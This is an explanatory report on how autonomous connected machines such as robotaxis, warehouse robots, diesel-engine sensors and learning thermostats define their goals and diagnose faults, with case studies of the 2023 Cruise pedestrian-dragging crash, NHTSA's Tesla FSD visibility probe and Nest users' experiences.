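# Safety and assurance of autonomous connected systems in the physical world

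## What does it mean for a connected system to control its own actions?

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without direct human control. A connected system is a physical machine whose sensing, decisions or updates depend partly on a network and remote services. Many machines now fit both descriptions, including robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, warehouse robots that steer around forklifts, and thermostats that work out when a household gets up and warm the house by then. The terms used to describe these machines come from business strategy, artificial intelligence, computer administration and safety engineering, and these fields use them inconsistently, especially "autonomy".

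### Four capabilities and one thermostat

*How Smart, Connected Products Are Transforming Competition* (Porter and Heppelmann, 2014) sorts the capabilities of connected products into monitoring, control, optimization and autonomy. Porter and Heppelmann wrote for company strategists, and Heppelmann ran a firm that sold software to manufacturers, so they were more interested in what the capabilities are worth than in how they fail. The scheme is still a good starting point because each capability depends on the earlier ones. For example, a product cannot control what it does not monitor.

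Connectivity serves two purposes in their account. It carries information between the product and its maker, its users and other products, and it lets some of the product's functions run on a remote server, which they call the product cloud. Part of the computation a thermostat uses to set a bedroom's temperature may therefore run in a data centre in another country.

Suppose the thermostat can only monitor. It measures the room temperature, logs when the boiler runs, and sends both to the owner's phone. A person reads the numbers and decides what to do.

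Control adds a rule, such as "below 19°C, run the boiler". The owner still picks the temperature and can now change it from the phone. Porter and Heppelmann give the example of a valve that shuts when pressure gets too high.

Optimization requires data about how the system has behaved in the past. After some months of logs, the software can estimate how fast the house warms on a cold morning and start the boiler as late as possible while still reaching 19°C by seven o'clock. The owner chooses the temperature and the time, and the software decides how to meet them. Predictive maintenance is also a form of optimization. Diebold, for example, monitors its cash machines for early signs of trouble and repairs them remotely when it can.

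At the level of autonomy, users no longer enter the temperature or the time. The thermostat infers both from when people turn the dial and move about the house. If the rooms warm more slowly than they should, it diagnoses a failing part and requests a technician. Porter and Heppelmann place the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, at the simple end of this level, below products that learn about their surroundings, detect when they need servicing, and adapt to their users' preferences.

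Self-diagnosis is a system's own judgement of whether its parts work and what has just happened to it. Adaptation is a change the system makes to its own behaviour or settings while in use, often to suit a person's preferences. With the simpler thermostats, a technician made the diagnosis and a resident stated the preference. The autonomous thermostat estimates both for itself, and either estimate can be wrong.

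People have a role even at the scheme's highest level, complete autonomy. Porter and Heppelmann's example is a Joy Global mining system that runs far underground while staff in a control centre on the surface monitor it and send technicians down when it needs human intervention.

### Whose goals?

A goal is a state of affairs that a system selects actions to bring about. A thermostat that picks its own temperature seems to have a goal of its own, and the phrase "its own goals" can mean three different things. People may have assigned the goal, such as reaching 19°C by 7:00. The system may have derived it as a step towards an assigned goal, such as having the boiler on by 6:20. Or the system may have generated it, meaning that it doesn't serve any goal that someone assigned.

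The inferred 19°C is hard to classify because no resident stated it. But the thermostat computes it to serve a goal its makers built in, roughly "keep these people comfortable without wasting gas", so it is a derived subgoal that rests on a guess about what the residents prefer.

The most careful attempt to say where generated goals begin is Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*. They wrote their definitions in Z, a specification language built on set theory, and the definitions nest:

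- An object is a set of attributes (perceivable features) together with a set of actions it is capable of.
- An agent is an object together with a non-empty set of goals, where a goal is a describable state of the environment.
- An autonomous agent is an agent together with a non-empty set of motivations, where a motivation is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals.

On this account, an object needs only to serve a goal to be an agent. A cup holding somebody's coffee is that person's agent because it serves their goal of storing the coffee. It is also an agent when someone turns it upside down and uses it as a paperweight, but it is only an object when it stands on a table and serves nobody. A robot with no power supply is also only an object, but it becomes an agent once it has power and a panel to rivet, even if the goal exists only implicitly in its hardware.

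If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would have no beginning, so some agents must generate their own goals, and they do this from motivations. A motivation such as greed describes no state of the world, but it can produce a goal, such as robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a factory robot with three motivations, which they call achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdown). When the battery runs low, the robot drops the goal of fitting tyres and generates the goal of recharging. When it is about to overheat, it generates the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno count this robot as autonomous, and they treat autonomy as all or nothing.

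The example is weaker than the definition. "Keeping its power up" looks like a describable state of affairs, which would make it a goal, and one that a designer put there. Recharging would then be a derived subgoal, and the tyre robot would be doing no more than a vacuum cleaner does when it returns to its dock. Luck and d'Inverno concede that they have not addressed how motivations produce goals. Without that account, whether a goal counts as derived or generated depends on how far back one traces its origin. Anyone who has to vouch for the machine should trace each goal all the way back, since a designer could have made a mistake at any step.

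Luck and d'Inverno's later note, *Autonomy*, distinguishes two views of autonomy. In the strong view, autonomy means generating one's own goals and has no degrees. In the weak view, it means independence, which a system can have more or less of. The note concludes that a system with strong autonomy cannot be controlled from outside. This follows from the definition rather than from any finding about machines, since a system does not qualify if an outsider can impose its goals. Designers can instead build constraints into the system by choosing its motivations and the mechanisms that turn them into goals.

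Luck and d'Inverno briefly mention that a machine with on-board control needs more and better processing of information about its environment. A built-in drive to avoid people does not protect anyone the sensors miss. Luck and d'Inverno also doubt that most problems require autonomy, and they describe strong autonomy as potentially very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles.

Today's robotaxis do not set their own overall goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated several systems on a scale of goal complexity from 0 to 5 and placed Waymo's cars at level 4. A system at that level breaks a complex goal into many subgoals, which it has to balance and order. A level 5 system can also generate its own goal structures without limit and interpret underspecified objectives. A Waymo car's main goal is to carry the passenger safely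 to a destination. Its subgoals include planning the route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules, and it trades off safety, speed and comfort as it drives. The passenger chooses the destination, and the car makes decisions along the way, such as when to change lanes. If such a car hurts someone, it will most likely be because it followed a bad subgoal or acted on bad information while driving to that destination.

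Industrial robots seem to work in a similar way. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) describes a fleet of mobile robots in which a global planner finds the best routes on predefined maps and a local planner keeps adjusting each path around moving obstacles. Both planners derive the robots' movements from an assigned task.

Connection complicates control because a machine may receive its goals from other machines. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) expected the components of self-managing computer systems to get their goals from their designers, from other components with authority over them, and from agreements with their peers. The person who wanted a goal may therefore be several steps removed from the machine that is assigned it.

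### What safety engineers mean, and why levels mislead

Safety engineers mostly define autonomy without considering where a system's goals come from. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the University of York, calls a system autonomous if it can take decisions "free from direct human control". *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) has nearly the same wording. The tyre robot, the robotaxi and the learning thermostat all meet this definition. This is the weak view of autonomy. It rules out only direct control, so a company may still set the rules and keep staff on call.

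The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) uses a stricter definition. Its *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes an autonomous system from a merely automated one by requiring that it contain AI and be able to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. By that definition, the thermostat with a fixed rule is automated, and the learning thermostat is debatable. Dstl points out that people want autonomous systems because they can handle the unexpected, but that this ability also makes their behaviour hard to vouch for.

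The York wording is the more practical of the two because developers can use it to determine which decisions take effect before any person has looked at them, and under what conditions. Hawkins and colleagues have developers write this down. In one of their examples, a robot delivers small packages around an office but relies on a human to load and unload them, so only the trip is autonomous.

People often quote a level of automation instead of going through that list. The best-known levels come from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) and apply to cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted them into a general scale for AI systems, in which the "principal" is whoever the system acts for.

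| Level | Cars (SAE) | AI systems in general (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | The system acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | One automated function assists the driver | One automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | Combined functions; the driver stays engaged | A range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over |
| 3 | The car does all the driving in some conditions; the driver must be ready to take over | The system does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions |
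| 4 | The car does all the driving in specific conditions, with no driver intervention | The system does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the others |
| 5 | The car does all the driving in all conditions | The system does all tasks without oversight |

Luckcuck warns against borrowing levels from one setting for use in another, where they may not map clearly. The original levels described remotely operated undersea systems. Later authors wrote others for spacecraft, cars and robots that work with people, and no single framework is universally accepted.

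The car scale assumes one task, driving, and one person, the driver, who may have to take the task back. A thermostat has no driver, and a spacecraft may be too far away for anyone to take over in time. Level 3 also means different things in different columns of the table. A level 3 car does all the driving while a human stands by, whereas a level 3 general system leaves the critical decisions to a human. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give level 3 to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because people start and end its games and deal with technical trouble, although nobody helps it choose a move. They give Waymo level 4, but this does not mean that a robotaxi needs less watching than a Go program.

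A level also leaves out the stakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate these on a separate scale, based on how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 because it acts only inside a simulated game, while Waymo scores 4 because it acts in traffic, where little can be undone.

### The loop, and where errors get in

Most engineers who build self-adjusting machines describe them with a loop that Kephart and Chess drew in 2003. Corporate computing installations had grown too complex for administrators to configure and repair by hand, so Kephart and Chess proposed attaching a software manager to each piece of equipment. The manager monitors the equipment and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it. All four steps share a store of knowledge, hence the usual abbreviation, MAPE-K. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in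 *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, separates a managed subsystem, which does the job users care about, from a managing subsystem, which adjusts it. In the thermostat example, the boiler and its switch are the managed subsystem, and the learning software is the managing subsystem.

On a cold morning, the monitor step collects the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the state of the boiler. It writes them into the knowledge store, which already holds a model of how fast the house warms, a record of whether the boiler is working properly, and the household's supposed preference for 19°C by seven. The analysis step predicts that the house will be too cold at seven. The planning step calculates that the boiler must start at twenty past six. The execution step starts it, and the system saves the result in the knowledge store for use the next day.

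*ActivFORMS* (2019) describes a loop in which the monitor updates the knowledge and the analyser uses that knowledge to decide whether the system needs to adapt. The analyser does not observe the house directly, so any error in the knowledge carries through to every later step.

A wrong self-diagnosis arises between monitoring and analysis. For example, the house may be warming slowly because somebody has left a window open, but the software attributes this to a weakening boiler and records that in the store as a fact. The planner then starts the heating earlier each day, the rooms reach 19°C on time, and the technician finds nothing wrong with the boiler. The reverse mistake is worse, because if the boiler is failing and the software attributes the slow warming to an open window, the early start hides the fault until the boiler stops.

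Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, list fifteen sources of uncertainty in such systems, several of which contribute to this kind of error. Sensors are noisy, monitoring may not be enough to tell which situation the system is in, and a system's adaptations can make its model of itself inaccurate, which they call model drift. Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*, describe a problem particular to robots. A robot's body may change shape during operation, so its software has to keep track of the body as well as the surroundings.

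The store can also hold a wrong preference, which the loop then uses as its target. For example, a resident with a fever turns the heating up for three days, and the thermostat records 23°C as the household's preference. Every step of the loop then works correctly, but towards a temperature nobody wants. Weyns and colleagues list the difficulty of specifying people's preferences accurately and, separately, the chance that goals will change later.

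If the system is wrong about the boiler, it will make false predictions, and a measurement may eventually contradict one of them. But its predictions can still match the measurements when it is wrong about what people want, because the room reaches 23°C as predicted. To correct that error, a person has to notice and object, and the software has to interpret the objection correctly.

One proposed repair, from the European project RoboSAPIENS, adds a "legitimate" phase between planning and execution, in which the system verifies and validates a planned adaptation against safety requirements. Sartaj and colleagues adopt this longer loop, MAPLE-K, in their research agenda. The added phase should catch plans that are obviously unsafe. How much it helps when the diagnosis is wrong depends on the information used for the check. If theck uses the same stored information as the planner, it will approve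 a plan that is safe for the machine described there, even if the real machine differs from that description.

*Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a study based on a survey of researchers, found that handling uncertainty involves every element of the loop. A system can also go wrong gradually, even when every step works properly. Mahdavi Hezavehi notes that an adaptation usually serves one goal but sets others back to some degree, and that these setbacks can accumulate until the system has moved well away from what its owners wanted.

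### The basic terms of safety

A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a robotaxi moving towards a pedestrian its sensors have missed. Hawkins and colleagues describe each hazardous scenario for an autonomous system as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of the environment and a decision the system makes. The decision must be considered together with the environment because the same decision may be harmless on a dry road and dangerous on ice.

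The operating domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend the system to act autonomously. Carmakers call it the "operational design domain". It is hard to describe at the right level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues observe that listing "doors" for an office robot is too coarse, since some sensors cannot detect a translucent door, and that listing "people" for a shuttle bus does not distinguish adults from children. But too much detail creates too many combinations to analyse.

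A fallback is the action a system takes when it can no longer rely on normal operation. For example, a robotaxi may stop or pull over, and a thermostat may hold a fixed temperature. Hawkins and colleagues require a strategy for minimising risk outside the operating domain. They also require evidence that the system recognises the domain's boundary, because it must detect that it needs a fallback before it can use one.

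Remote assistance is help from a person elsewhere who answers the system's questions or guides it. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system during use and can overrule it. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables many units or safeguards at once. Connection creates new sources of such failures, such as a faulty update that can reach a whole fleet overnight.

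Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system has a property such as safety, but it is not a guarantee. Dstl advises assessors to try to make the system misbehave, and adds that those who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. If the system adapts, it may no longer match the one the argument described. Weyns and colleagues therefore want people and the system itself to keep producing evidence for as long as it operates. They also say the argument must be up to date before the system does anything that the previous version did not cover.

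## How does such a system diagnose itself, and how does the diagnosis fail?

Engineers divide self-diagnosis into three steps: detection, isolation and recovery. Detection means finding that something is wrong. Isolation means finding which part is at fault and, if possible, the kind of fault. Recovery is the system's response, such as ignoring a sensor, slowing down or starting a fallback. A thermostat that records an open window as a weakening boiler has detected a real problem but failed at isolation, because it has stored the wrong cause.

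*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, an error is a gap between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. For example, a cracked camera lens is a fault, a pedestrian missing from the car's list of nearby objects is an error, and not braking is a failure. A system usually has to infer the fault from the errors, and the same error can have several causes. The paper sorts these causes into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of them. It counts fog and glare as faults, even though they don't break the sensor. Distinguishing them from hardware damage still matters for recovery, because a technician can replace a lens but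 the car has to slow down for fog.

### The innovation test

To detect an error, a system needs something to compare a reading with. In most robots this comes from state estimation, in which software combines sensor data over time to estimate where the robot is and how it is moving. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) places state estimation in the "think" stage of a see-think-act loop. The standard tool is the Kalman filter. Before each reading arrives, the filter predicts the reading and how uncertain that prediction is. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual reading.

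The gap between the measured and predicted values is called the innovation, ν. Its expected variance, S, is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor's noise. For a single measured quantity, the test computes

d² = ν² / S

and rejects the reading if d² is above a threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution and S is right, d² for a healthy sensor follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. For several quantities at once, S becomes a covariance matrix and the formula becomes d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν. The 1% threshold then rises to 9.21 for two quantities and 11.34 for three.

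Suppose a warehouse robot measures its distance to a wall, the filter predicts 400 cm, and the innovation has a standard deviation of 5 cm. A reading of 408 cm gives d² = 64/25 = 2.56 and passes. A reading of 415 cm gives d² = 225/25 = 9, so the filter discards it. Scaling by S makes the test stricter when the prediction is more certain. If the robot had moved for a while without readings and the standard deviation had grown to 20 cm, the same 15 cm gap would pass easily.

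The sensor takes 20 readings a second, so a threshold that healthy readings exceed only 1% of the time still makes the filter reject about 12 healthy readings every minute. If the real standard deviation is 6 cm and the engineers set it at 5 cm, the number rises to about 38. Discarding a few good readings does little harm, but stopping the robot 12 times a minute would make it useless, so designers usually require several rejections in a row before a fallback starts. Requiring three in a row reduces false alarms to about one every 14 hours, but only if the errors are independent, and they aren't when low sun or a cloud of dust spoils many consecutive readings.

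The test is worse at detecting slow faults. Suppose the robot is standing still and its range sensor starts to drift by 1 mm per reading. The filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each reading, so the estimate follows the drift. The innovation settles at 5 mm, where a fifth of it equals the drift per reading. The drift then adds only 0.01 to d² on average, far below the rejection threshold of 6.63, and rejections rise from 12 a minute to about 12.4. After a minute the estimate is 1.2 metres wrong, while the filter still reports an uncertainty of about 2 cm.

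A test that averages the signed innovations would catch this drift. Over a minute the random errors mostly cancel, and the remaining 5 mm is about three and a half times what chance would typically produce. But the robot steers by the wrong distance during the minute it takes to collect the data.

### Which sensor is wrong?

A large innovation, the difference between a sensor's reading and its predicted value, does not show which of the two is wrong. The problem gets worse when software predicts each sensor's reading from the others, because one faulty reading then distorts the predictions for healthy sensors. The sensor whose reading differs most from its prediction may therefore be healthy.

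*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (Dahiya and Gupta, 2026) tests a way around this problem. It uses measurements from a 12-litre truck engine at 217 combinations of speed and torque, with artificial faults added to one of five sensors at a time. The software analyses readings from 20 of these operating points together and first decides whether to raise an alarm. To find the faulty sensor, it replaces a suspect reading with an estimate computed from other measurements and checks whether this improves the prediction of a different sensor's reading. If it does so consistently, the suspect sensor is probably the faulty one. A classifier then picks one of five fault types, and a final model decides whether the diagnosis is reliable enough to report.

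Dahiya and Gupta tested the software at engine speeds they had left out of its training. Across 31,500 groups with an injected fault, it issued a diagnosis for 77.3%, and 92.1% of those diagnoses had both the sensor and the fault type right. So about 71% of the faulty groups got a correct diagnosis, 6% got a wrong one and 23% got none.

Diagnostic accuracy depended heavily on the type of fault. Almost every diagnosis was correct when the fault was added noise, but only 63.1% were correct for scaling faults, in which the sensor reads too high or too low by a fixed percentage, and 65.2% for readings capped at an upper limit. Dahiya and Gupta also tested faults that were new to the software, including stuck readings and simultaneous faults in two sensors. In 90.2% to 98.5% of these cases, the software reported one of its five existing fault types, so the step meant to withhold doubtful diagnoses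 rarely did so.

The software also diagnosed faults where there were none, in 169 of 2,520 healthy groups, or 6.7%. All of these false diagnoses came from two of the 21 test runs, and those two runs used the same set of engine speeds. If each run had an equal share of the healthy groups, the software diagnosed a fault in about 70% of the healthy groups in those two runs. A truck that usually ran at unfamiliar engine speeds might therefore report faults constantly, while an identical truck on another route reported none.

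These results all come from one engine running steadily, with synthetic faults and the same 217 measurements reused many times. Real faults in a moving truck could be easier or harder to diagnose.

### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 6.7% looks tolerable next to a detection rate of 77.3%. Whether it is tolerable depends on how common faults are, which the test results cannot show because Dahiya and Gupta chose how many faults to inject. Assume that 1 group in 1,000 contains a fault. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a diagnosis points to a real one:

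P(fault | diagnosis) = (0.773 × 0.001) / (0.773 × 0.001 + 0.067 × 0.999) ≈ 0.011

So only about 1% of diagnoses would point to a real fault. Even if 1 group in 100 were faulty, only about 10% would.

Dahiya and Gupta also tried an isolation method that accounts for correlations between the sensors' errors. It issued a diagnosis for fewer of the faulty groups (63.4%), and only 87.1% of those diagnoses were correct. But it diagnosed faults in just 0.2% of healthy groups, which makes a large difference when faults are rare.

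| Out of a million groups, with 1 in 1,000 faulty | Testing replacements | Accounting for correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty groups diagnosed | 773 | 634 |
| Healthy groups diagnosed | about 67,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share of diagnoses that point to a real fault | about 1% | about 24% |

The 24% figure is rough, since 0.2% of 2,520 is only about five groups. Still, anyone who compared the two methods by how many faults they catch would choose the one that produces more than thirty times as many false alarms.

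A second diagnosis can help a lot if its errors are independent of those of the first. Another test with the same detection and false-alarm rates would raise the 1% to about 12%, and a third would raise it to about 60%. Running the same model again at the same engine speed adds much less, because it will probably repeat its mistake.

How certain a system must be before it acts depends on how much harm the action would do if the diagnosis were wrong. Dahiya and Gupta's work on recovery from faulty fuel-flow readings shows this. They used software to replace the readings with estimates and measured the error in calculated carbon dioxide emissions, assuming that 1% of hours had a faulty sensor. With no correction, the average error was 0.0529 kg per engine-hour. Replacing every fuel reading raised it to 0.3488 kg because the estimates were less accurate than the healthy readings they replaced.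 Replacing a reading only when the evidence clearly identified the fuel sensor as the faulty one cut the error to 0.00855 kg. This rule left about a third of the faulty fuel readings uncorrected but altered no healthy ones.

### A true alarm and a harmful fallback

The best-documented case of a wrong self-diagnosis on a public road involved a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed it from an investigation report Cruise had commissioned. The car's software correctly detected a collision, but then misclassified it and chose a fallback that made the victim's injuries worse.

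On the evening of October 2, 2023, the robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with nobody on board and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the robotaxi had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in the robotaxi's lane.

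| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses its continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
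| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane, so the misdiagnosis was only one of several failures.

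Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains why the car moved again. After a collision, a subsystem decided whether the car should pull out of traffic or stay where it was, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Because the software had recorded a side impact, it told the car to pull over.

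The classification relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the pedestrian was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them after the collision but did not classify or track them. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a check of each component would presumably have found no fault. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the parts worked as designed but the design could not handle the situation.

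The car stopped dragging the woman after a second self-diagnosis. Her body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the software detected a loss of traction. It still had not recognised that somebody was under the car, but it responded to the wheel slip by stopping, which was the right action anyway. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A fallback is safer if it is appropriate for every plausible diagnosis, as stopping often is.

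Pulling over after a collision makes sense only if the probability that someone is under the car, multiplied by the harm of dragging them, is less than the harm of blocking a lane until a person has looked. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a few minutes, the car should stay put unless that probability is below 1 in 10,000. In this case the probability must have been far higher, because the software had braked for an object that it treated as a possible pedestrian, and the car then hit that object.

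Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had begun to pull over by then. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until its software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car. But stopped Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have pushed designers towards pulling over quickly.

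Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company wrote that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2. It installed the update on its supervised test fleet and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to service. Cruise did not explain in the filing how the updated subsystem distinguishes a frontal impact from a side impact, so outsiders cannot tell whether the repair covers other collisions the software might misread.

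### Can a Tesla tell when it cannot see?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. If its cameras cannot see well enough, the software has to detect this and warn the driver in time.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after reports of crashes in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had narrowed this to a failure of self-diagnosis. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected defect is that FSD's "degradation detection system" does not detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The same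 document upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall.

Tesla developed its system for detecting impaired cameras when it began dropping radar in 2021 in favor of cameras alone. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is examining six more incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's files contained more such crashes, and in each, Full Self-Driving (FSD) had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

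Tesla began work on an update to its detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the updated system.

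Nine crashes show that the detection system can miss poor visibility, but not how often, because crash files leave out cases in which it warned the driver in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so some may be missing. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA therefore asks for the numbers needed for a calculation like the one for the diesel engine. These include counts of true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases, and the threshold at which the software classifies visibility as degraded. The agency also asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

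Several of NHTSA's questions concern the drawbacks of reducing false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla changed to stop cars braking needlessly in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, but a designer might soften an alert that is usually false. A driver may then overlook the alert when it is correct.

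The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), in which the agency gave Tesla until September 23, 2026 to answer eight of the questions, including the one about needless braking. No recall or closing decision has been made public since, so it is still an open question whether the system has a safety defect in the legal sense.

### Why a system cannot fully check itself

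Fog can make an occupied road look empty to a camera. If the camera doesn't detect the vehicle ahead and the system didn't predict one, the innovation (the difference between the reading and the prediction) is small. Any self-check can miss an error that affects the reading and the prediction in the same way.

No calculation on sensor readings alone can reveal a fault that alters them exactly as a change in the true state would. Without noise, the readings are z = Hx + f, where x is the true state, H converts that state into ideal readings and f is the fault. If f = Hδ for some change of state δ, then z = H(x + δ), which is what healthy sensors would read in the state x + δ.

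A robot with only one range sensor cannot detect a constant error in its readings. If it has two sensors and one reads 10 cm too long, the robot can detect a fault because the readings disagree, but it cannot isolate the fault, because the other sensor might be reading 10 cm too short. With a third sensor, the robot can isolate the fault by majority vote, as long as only one sensor has failed. It still cannot detect an equal error in all three.

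Extra copies of a sensor therefore protect against independent faults but do little against a common cause, such as a low sun that makes three cameras fail at once. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as largely immune to poor lighting and resilient in bad weather, although it has its own problems, such as false echoes. Newsday reported in March 2026 that other companies' autonomous vehicles add radar or lidar to their cameras. Possenti and colleagues also warn that software that combines data from several sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car then continues to drive normally with less protection against the next fault.

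Extra sensors also add expense and weight. The alternative, called analytical redundancy, is to check a sensor against a value calculated from other measurements, as the diesel software does. This relies less on hardware and more on the model behind the calculation. If the engine has changed, the model's predictions will be wrong and a healthy sensor will look faulty. Dahiya and Gupta therefore caution that an alarm does not confirm a sensor failure. A separate runtime monitor has the same limitation if it uses the same sensors and model.

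Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, have the robot move so that its existing sensors provide more information about a possible fault. If a robot's camera suddenly finds few distinct points in its image, the robot may be facing a blank surface, or its lens may be damaged. For each possible fault, the software computes what its tests should show if that fault were present and the robot made a particular movement. Turning away should bring the points back if the surface is blank, but not if the lens is damaged. The software picks a movement for which the hypotheses predict clearly different results, with a penalty for straying from the mission, and then updates the probability of each hypothesis.

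Han and colleagues demonstrate the method on a space robot that navigates by camera near an asteroid. The robot turns to distinguish sensor damage from difficult viewing conditions. They judge how informative a movement is by how far it shifts the expected test results from their baseline, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The method can help resolve the ambiguity in the algebra above because two explanations that fit the same readings may not both fit the readings after a turn.

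Diagnosis through movement still depends on a list of faults written in advance, and on experiments that show how each fault affects the tests. Han and colleagues also assume that only one fault is present at a time. The diesel software shows what can happen when a fault is not on the list. The movement must also be harmless. A spacecraft with room around it can turn to test its camera, but a car that has just hit something cannot safely move to find out what it hit. The Cruise robotaxi's movement did produce useful evidence, the wheel slip that made it stop, but the wheels slipped only because the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

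## What goes wrong when it adapts to changing preferences?

A preference is what a person wants from the system. People change their minds and rarely explain why they changed a setting, so a system that adapts to preferences may misread the reason for their behaviour, or respond too slowly after a preference has really changed. It may also change what the person wants instead of adapting to it, or serve one person's preference well while putting other people at risk.

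### Guests, fevers and empty houses

The Nest, which went on sale in late 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It cost $249 at a time when a programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. It built a schedule over about a week from the temperature changes people made, and kept revising it afterwards. If its motion sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the software treated the house as empty and switched to an energy-saving temperature.

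For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had installed a Nest, and ten of them also kept diaries for three weeks. One man was happy with his Nest in February 2012 but was thinking of uninstalling it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to visit and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest learned to do the same every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers.

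The Nest had recorded the setting correctly, but it had no information about the reason for it, and the family had no convenient way to mark the change as temporary. A thermostat that learns from one dial also doesn't distinguish between the people who use it. Another participant wrote his schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his relatives, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low.

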